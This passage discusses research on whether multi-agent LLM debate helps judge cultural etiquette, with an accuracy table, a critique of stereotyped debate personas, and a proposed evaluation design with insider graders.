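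| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone, without the relevant rule of etiquette | 49.5% |
| Gemma 2 (small) alone, without the rule | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 alone, with the rule | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 (small) alone, with the rule | 68.9% |
| Both after a debate, with the larger model as judge | 79.7% |
| The larger model alone, without the rule | 55.8% |
| The larger model alone, with the rule | 79.2% |

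The debate helped the small models, but the pair did no better than the larger model would have done alone. Seeing the rule raised the larger model's own accuracy by 23 points. An outsider's main difficulty is that she doesn't have the rule, and for the smell of jasmine there may be no written rule. The experiment shows that models can apply a known custom better after discussing it, but it doesn't show whether a debate would help a person who doesn't know the custom.

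Debaters can also introduce stereotypes. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), the models play people from different cultures. One character values "social harmony" and "face-saving", and another "family honor" and "religious duty". The prompt also includes the instruction "Don't over-analyze, such as what these cultural actions indicate or mean." That may keep a debate short, but an editor dealing with a thick error needs to know what the action means.

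A proper test could start with the stories in *JuICE*. One group of outsiders would judge the stories without help, and another would use a debate or a helper model. Researchers would train a model on each group's judgments, have both models write new stories, and ask insiders to grade these without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing both models with a third trained on insiders' judgments would show how much room for improvement there was.

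Disagreement among insiders would complicate the grading. Two insiders can differ on taste or connotation without either being mistaken, so even experts wouldn't score 100%. If two Javanese graders agree on only 70 stories out of 100, an outsider who agrees with each of them on 65 is doing almost as well as an insider. The researchers would first need to choose graders who resemble the stories' intended readers and measure how often those graders agree.
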